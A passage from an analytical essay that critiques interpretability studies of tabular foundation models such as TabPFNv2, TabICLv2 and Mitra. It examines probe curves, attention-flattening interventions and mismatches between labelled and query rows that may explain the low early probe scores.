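Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic version of the probe out of their main analysis because its direction depended too much on the penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty they tried. But of the 30 features with the largest weights without a penalty, about 23 remained in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under one ten times stronger, and only 4 under one a hundred times stronger.

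## One task, three tabular models: a case worked through

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) plotted layer-wise curves for networks that perform the same task about equally well, and then intervened on them. Most of the distinctions made so far apply to their study, and some count against their conclusions.

The networks are TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. Each takes a table in which some rows have labels (example rows), such as patients with a known diagnosis, and predicts the labels of the other rows (query rows). The weights stay the same from one table to the next, so the network must infer from the example rows how each table's columns relate to its labels. On 49 datasets with two to ten classes, TabPFNv2 classified 85.4% of query rows correctly, TabICLv2 86.4% and Mitra 86.0%. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 predicted the same label for 93%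 of rows.

Their designs differ:

- TabPFNv2 keeps a vector for every cell of the table. In each of its 12 blocks, cells exchange information across rows and across columns.
- TabICLv2 compresses each row into a single vector, then passes these vectors through a stack of 12 blocks in which whole rows exchange information. The example rows' labels join their vectors just before the stack.
- Mitra resembles TabPFNv2, but keeps each row's label in a slot of its own.

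### The curves side by side

The table gives the percentage accuracy on query rows. Biloš and colleagues number the blocks from 0, so block 11 is the last. The nearest-neighbour readout takes a vote among the five example rows whose activations are closest to the query row's.

| Block | TabPFNv2, linear probe | TabICLv2, nearest neighbours | TabICLv2, Euclidean centroids | TabICLv2, cosine centroids |
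|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 39.4 | – | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| 0 | 30.7 | 82.4 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 82.5 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| 2 | 28.7 | 82.7 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| 3 | 44.6 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| 4 | 52.2 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| 6 | 46.0 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| 7 | 47.0 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| 8 | 46.7 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
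| 11 | 60.2 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 |

Probe accuracy on TabPFNv2 jumps by 31 points at block 9 and falls by 20 at the last block, even though the network correctly classifies 85.4% of rows from the last block's output. The jump at block 9 stayed between 29 and 32 points when Biloš and colleagues varied the probe's penalty on large weights by a factor of 10,000.

In TabICLv2, how much the stack seems to contribute depends on the readout. From the first block to the last, the nearest-neighbour readout gains 3.2 points and the centroid readout gains 9.3. A linear probe gains 4.7 points, from 81.2% at the stack's input to 85.9% at the last block. The neighbour results alone might suggest that the stack hardly matters, while the centroid results suggest steady progress through most of it. These results are compatible because a neighbour vote succeeds if a query row has a few rows of its own class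 nearby, even when the class as a whole lies in several scattered groups. The centroid readout does badly on such a class, so the stack may mainly be drawing the groups together. The same neighbour vote on the table's raw columns, with no network, scores 77.2%.

The stack holds about 95% of TabICLv2's parameters. The full network beats the linear probe at the stack's input by 5.2 points, more than a quarter of that probe's errors. Biloš and colleagues nevertheless write that the stack "adds only marginal accuracy" to what the earlier stages provide, and suggest that a lighter design could recover most of the performance. They may be right, but testing this would require training such a design, and the curve gives little evidence about whether the existing network would work without its stack.

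Scores with Euclidean and cosine centroids never differed by more than 0.3 points, as expected if the centroids at each block have similar lengths. Mahalanobis distance did much worse. With five neighbours at the last block, it scored 68.9%, compared with 85.7% for Euclidean distance. Biloš and colleagues think this is because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few example rows.

On the 45 datasets they could use, Mitra's linear probe rose gradually from 57.6% after the first block to 77.7% after the ninth, never gaining more than 2.1 points in any block after the second. It then fell unevenly to 67.6% after the last. These results don't support their description of Mitra's curve as a late jump like TabPFNv2's.

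### Flattening the attention

In an attention step, each query row receives a weighted average of information from the example rows. At block 9 of TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues found that these weights concentrate on a few rows, mostly of the query's own class. They propose that the network acts as if it took a weighted vote:

p(c) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ [yᵢ = c]

Here αᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ is the weight that attention head h gives to example row i, H is the number of heads, and the bracket is 1 if row i has label c and 0 otherwise. If a single head gave weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to rows labelled "ill", "healthy" and "ill", the vote for "ill" would be 0.8. Across the 49 datasets, the vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the network's probabilities.

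To test whether the network's output depends on these weights, they gave every example row the same weight at block 9 and ran the remaining blocks as usual. Accuracy on a panel of ten datasets fell from 87.4% to 48.8%, which is about the accuracy of always guessing the most common class on the full set of 49 datasets. The output therefore depends on selective attention at block 9, where the probe curve jumps.

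However, the edit is coarse because it removes whatever the attention step was carrying, whether or not that was a vote over labels. A sharper test would redirect attention from rows of one class to equally similar rows of another and check that the prediction moves to the second class. It is also not clear that block 9 is special. On the same ten datasets, removing the feed-forward step from any one block reduced accuracy to 41.5% on average, so Biloš and colleagues call the attention "one part of a working circuit".

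That last figure is in doubt. Elsewhere in the paper, removing a single feed-forward step lowers accuracy by less than 3 points at seven of the 12 blocks. According to the accompanying text, these losses were measured with a retrained probe at block 9, but the list includes blocks 10 and 11, which run after block 9 and cannot affect a probe there. They look more like losses in the network's own accuracy. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped whole layers in six tabular models, including TabPFNv2, and generally found little or no loss for middle and late layers, which fits the smaller figures better.

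In TabICLv2, flattening attention at the first block cost 2.3 points and at the last block 0.2. Removing a single block altogether cost less than 3 points. Flattening several blocks at once did far more damage:

| Blocks of TabICLv2 with uniform attention | Network's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 86.2 |
| First three | 81.0 |
| Last three | 80.4 |
| First six | 78.9 |
| Last six | 73.7 |
| All twelve | 57.2 |

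The blocks can substitute for one another, so only editing them together shows that the network depends on them. The drop in accuracy also varies widely around the average. With all 12 blocks flattened, accuracy fell by 78 points on one dataset, but by no more than 5 on 12 of the 48 real and synthetic datasets in that breakdown.

With all its attention flattened, the network scored 24 points lower than a linear probe on the stack's input. The class was still decodable before the stack, but the stack could no longer transmit it to the output. Part of the 29-point drop may have come from feeding later blocks activations that never occurred in training, so it does not measure how much the stack's attention normally contributes.

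#### A probe kept and a probe refitted

In the most informative experiment on TabICLv2, Biloš and colleagues removed the last of its three column-embedding blocks, which compresses each row into a vector before the stack. They then applied both a frozen and a retrained probe. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Part removed | Network | Frozen probe, stack input | Retrained probe, stack input | Frozen probe, last block | Retrained probe, last block |
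|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Last column-embedding block | 58.3 | 55.5 | 75.2 | 70.4 | 60.2 |
| Block 5 of the stack | 84.5 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 82.7 |

At the stack's input, the retrained probe lost only 6 points of accuracy and the frozen probe lost 26. Most of the class information survived the removal, but in a form the frozen probe could not decode. The network's accuracy fell by 28 points, close to the frozen probe's drop, presumably because the stack also kept its old weights. The retrained probe's result alone would have made the removal look almost harmless.

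In the last two columns, the frozen probe oddly scored higher than the retrained probe at the last block after the removal, 70.4% against 60.2%. The frozen probe is itself a linear rule, so a better linear readout existed than the one refitting found. This counts against Biloš and colleagues' conclusion that the late activations no longer organise the classes linearly, even for a fresh probe. Refitting may have missed the better readout because the rows used for fitting differed from the rows used for testing, a problem that also affects the TabPFNv2 curve.

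In another test, they corrupted the input labels or an early block, then restored one block's activations from a clean run. Accuracy recovered completely at every block they tried in TabPFNv2 and in TabICLv2's stack. This could hardly have singled out any block, because later blocks will reproduce the clean output if an edit restores everything they receive. At TabICLv2's last column-embedding block, however, restoring activations undid only 4% of the damage from shuffled labels. The labels enter the stack after that block, so restoring its activations could not replace the shuffled labels.

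### Swapping the readouts

If the models turn activations into predictions in different ways, a readout that works on one model should fail on another. Biloš and colleagues applied four readouts to each model. The linear head in the table is a newly fitted linear probe.

| Model | Network's own accuracy (%) | Attention vote (%) | Five nearest neighbours (%) | Centroids (%) | Linear head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
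| TabPFNv2 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 61.7 |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 |

The centroid readout loses 33 points on TabPFNv2 and 1 on TabICLv2, while the vote loses 5 points on TabPFNv2 and 39 on TabICLv2. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, but their activations are arranged differently. The centroid readout alone would have given a badly misleading picture of TabPFNv2.

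Nobody edited either network in this swap, so the table is evidence only about accessibility. The swap is not a direct causal test, although Biloš and colleagues call it one.

The choice of layer also affects the comparison. The vote uses attention weights from block 9 of TabPFNv2, but the centroids and neighbours use its last block, where the linear probe does 18 points worse than at block 9. Mitra's readouts all come from the ninth block, where its probe peaks. It is unclear how well the centroids and neighbours would do at block 9 of TabPFNv2. The paper gives two different figures, 54% and 77%, for how often single nearest neighbours at that block agree with the network's predictions.

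The standard for a good match was also applied somewhat unevenly. A rule had to come within 3 points of the network's accuracy, and Biloš and colleagues say that Mitra's vote fails this test because it falls 4.5 points below the network. TabPFNv2's vote falls 5.0 points below its network on the same datasets, but they still treat it as a faithful description because it passed the criteria on 40 of the 49 individual datasets. TabPFNv2's vote does worst with many classes. On some ten-class collections of handwritten digits, its correlation with the network's probabilities drops to between 0.71 and 0.76.

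#### A rule the network cannot be following

For TabICLv2, the rule that works is the nearest-centroid readout, with centroids taken from the example rows at the last block. It gives the same answer as the network on 92% of rows. But after the last block, the network computes its prediction from the query row's vector alone. Setting all the example rows' vectors to zero at that point would move every centroid to the origin and ruin the readout, but it would not change any prediction. Like the disconnected unit, the centroids at the last block have no effect on the network's predictions.

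The centroid rule can still match the network's predictions even if the network doesn't use it. Training may have aligned the centroids with the output layer's weights, as in neural collapse, so that both usually give the same class. Earlier blocks might compute something like a class average, since attention gives them access to the example rows. Testing that would require editing the example rows before the last block.

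The centroid rule reproduces the network's choices much better than its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the network and 0.46 for the rule. Multiplying all distances by a suitable constant might close much of the rule's gap without changing any prediction, so the gap is weak evidence against the rule.

Biloš and colleagues write that their rules are "not claims about internal computation" but simple descriptions of inputs and outputs, useful because they predict failures. Elsewhere they go further and say that TabICLv2 "pools entire classes into prototypes" and that the models reach the same accuracy with a different algorithm. Their evidence supports the input-output descriptions better than it supports these stronger claims.

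The failures that version predicts are a fair test of it. Biloš and colleagues damaged the data tables in ways that should hurt a readout based on similarity between rows. Hub poisoning flips the labels of the example rows closest to all the others. A rank warp replaces each value with its rank within its column, which keeps the order but erases distances. The table gives the loss of accuracy on 24 datasets. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many decision trees, and the small neural network is an ordinary classifier. Both were trained from scratch on each damaged data table.

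| Damage to the table | TabPFNv2 (points lost) | TabICLv2 (points lost) | XGBoost (points lost) | Small neural network (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub poisoning | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Rank warp | 8.0 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 4.3 |

Biloš and colleagues compare the first two models with the neural network and conclude that the extra losses come from the readouts. XGBoost's results weaken this argument, because it uses neither votes among similar rows nor class averages, yet it lost more than either model to hub poisoning and nearly as much as TabPFNv2 to the rank warp.

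### Scores below the majority rate

Over the 49 datasets, always guessing the most common class scores about 50%. The probe on TabPFNv2 beats that baseline at only one of the first nine blocks and drops to 28.7% at block 2. Biloš and colleagues describe the early scores as near chance and infer that readable class structure forms late.

A mere lack of class information in the layer would not explain scores this low, because a probe that finds nothing useful should predict the most common class and score about 50%. Overfitting could scatter its predictions and lower the score somewhat, but block 2 still scored only 30.6% with the strongest penalty tested. More likely, the probe learned a rule from one kind of row and was then tested on another.

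Only the example rows carry their own labels as input. Ye, Liu and Chao (2025) explain in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* that the network fills a query row's label position with a placeholder, such as the average label. They call the resulting activations of the two kinds of row "non-comparable".

A small example shows how this could push accuracy below the majority rate. Suppose there are three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with 45%, 10% and 45% of the rows, and one unit that holds the label. A probe fitted to the example rows relies on that unit and classifies all of them correctly. In every query row, the unit holds the average label, which is 1. The probe assigns all the query rows to class 1 and scores 10%, far below the 45% it would get by always guessing class 0 or class 2. Other units might separate the query rows' classes perfectly, but the probe doesn't use them because the label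 unit was enough to fit the example rows.

Whether this happened depends on which rows the probe saw, and the paper describes that in two ways. The main text says Biloš and colleagues fitted probes to the example rows and tested them on the query rows. The methods appendix says they fitted probes to 80% of the example rows and tested them on the other 20%. In that case, both sets would carry their own labels, and a probe could score highly from the start by reading them. The low early scores fit the main text's description.

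One of their side experiments supports the same conclusion. They chose the centroid readout's layer for each dataset by held-out accuracy, which for TabPFNv2 typically meant block 0. The readout's accuracy then fell to 30.5%, compared with 52.3% when they always used the last block. Choosing the layer by accuracy on the query rows used for scoring could not have lowered the result, but choosing it by accuracy on held-out example rows could, because early blocks still hold those rows' own labels almost unchanged.

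If this account is right, the probe has learned to read the label position, and it would start to work on query rows once the network had written an answer there in the same format. Selective attention at block 9 could write that answer by copying labels from similar example rows, which would explain the jump. The curve would then show when query rows come to resemble labelled rows, and the class might have been readable from them in another format much earlier.

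#### Probes that avoid the mismatch

Ye and colleagues removed the mismatch by splitting the example rows into ten parts. They hid the labels of one part at a time, ran that part through TabPFNv2 as query rows and stored the activations, so every row used for fitting had passed through the network without its label. *TabOmics* (2026), which describes a model for biological tables, uses the same precaution.

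With activations collected this way, a linear classifier on the last layer did slightly better than TabPFNv2 itself. Its average rank among six methods on 29 datasets was 2.45, where 1 is best, and the network's was 3.12. This result is hard to reconcile with a probe that scores 25 points below the network at the same layer. Classifiers on the sixth and ninth layers had average ranks of 5.03 and 4.72, so these results also show the class becoming easier to read late in the network, but they don't show the fall at the end.

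The mismatch may not be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues also tested a classifier on the last layer without their correction, and it still ranked 3.43, close to the network. If labelled and unlabelled rows were badly mismatched there, the classifier should have done much worse. The two studies may also have extracted different parts of each row's activation, which could matter as much as the choice of rows.

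Balef and colleagues likewise fitted their linear probes only to query rows, after moving half of the labelled rows into the query set and hiding their labels. In a separate test, they trained a copy of each model's own output module further for each layer, using artificial tables. These copies predicted well even from early layers in all six models, including TabPFNv2, while the original output module worked well only on later layers. The copies can combine signals nonlinearly, so a linear probe might not succeed as early. Still, the result suggests that the first nine blocks of TabPFNv2 hold much more usable class information than one would infer from scores of 29% to 52%.

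The attention experiment used no probe, so none of this undermines it. TabPFNv2 depends on its attention at block 9 whether or not the class could be decoded from an earlier block.

### Inferring steps from probes alone

A few months earlier, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) had studied TabPFNv2 without interventions in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*. They used the version that predicts numbers, on tables whose target followed a known formula, such as z = a·b + c. Linear probes could recover the product a·b from the middle layers, but did less well at the last layer. Gupta and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the network follows the order of operations, multiplying before it adds.

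The probes do not succeed in that order. The probe for the product improved sharply at layer 6, but a probe for the final answer z already did very well at layer 5. If decodability showed when the network computes a quantity, the network would have computed z before the product it supposedly used to get there. The comparison is loose because the two probes read different parts of the activation, but it gives no evidence that the network multiplies first.

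The product a·b may also be decodable because of simple algebra. Gupta and colleagues could also recover the inputs a, b and c at layer 5 from the position that holds the answer. Since a·b = z − c, a linear probe that can read both z and c from a layer can also read the product by subtraction. For a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5, the probe needs only 17 − 5 = 12. The network might have reached 17 without computing the product as a separate step.

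An interchange intervention could tell these apart by replacing the value 12 along the product's direction with 20 from another row. A network that still has to add c should then output 25. If the output stays at 17, the network may not have been using the product from that direction at that layer, or it could have used a second copy elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues leave such experiments to future work. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) has since examined the causal question for a later version, TabPFN-2.5.

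Two of their other inferences have similar gaps. Their probes became less accurate as they added hidden layers, and they took this as evidence that the network stores these quantities linearly. But deeper probes can also do worse because they are harder to fit. They also tried to recover the coefficients α and β from tables where z = αx + βy. This failed when they pooled activations from separate tables, but worked when they combined all the tables into one and added a column identifying which pair of coefficients applied to each row. They rightly caution that the successful probe probably recognised which pair a row belonged to instead of decoding the coefficients.

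Finally, Gupta and colleagues tried the logit lens, which converged on the right answer only around layer 8, three layers after the probes could read it. They see this as a sign of some inefficiency on simple tasks, but also say the layers in between convert the answer into the format the output layer needs. Biloš and colleagues' attention experiment shows that the late layers matter in this version too. Flattening attention at block 9 reduced the share of variation the network could predict from 79% to 59% on ten real datasets. Those datasets are much harder than a·b + c, so the arithmetic case still needs its own test.
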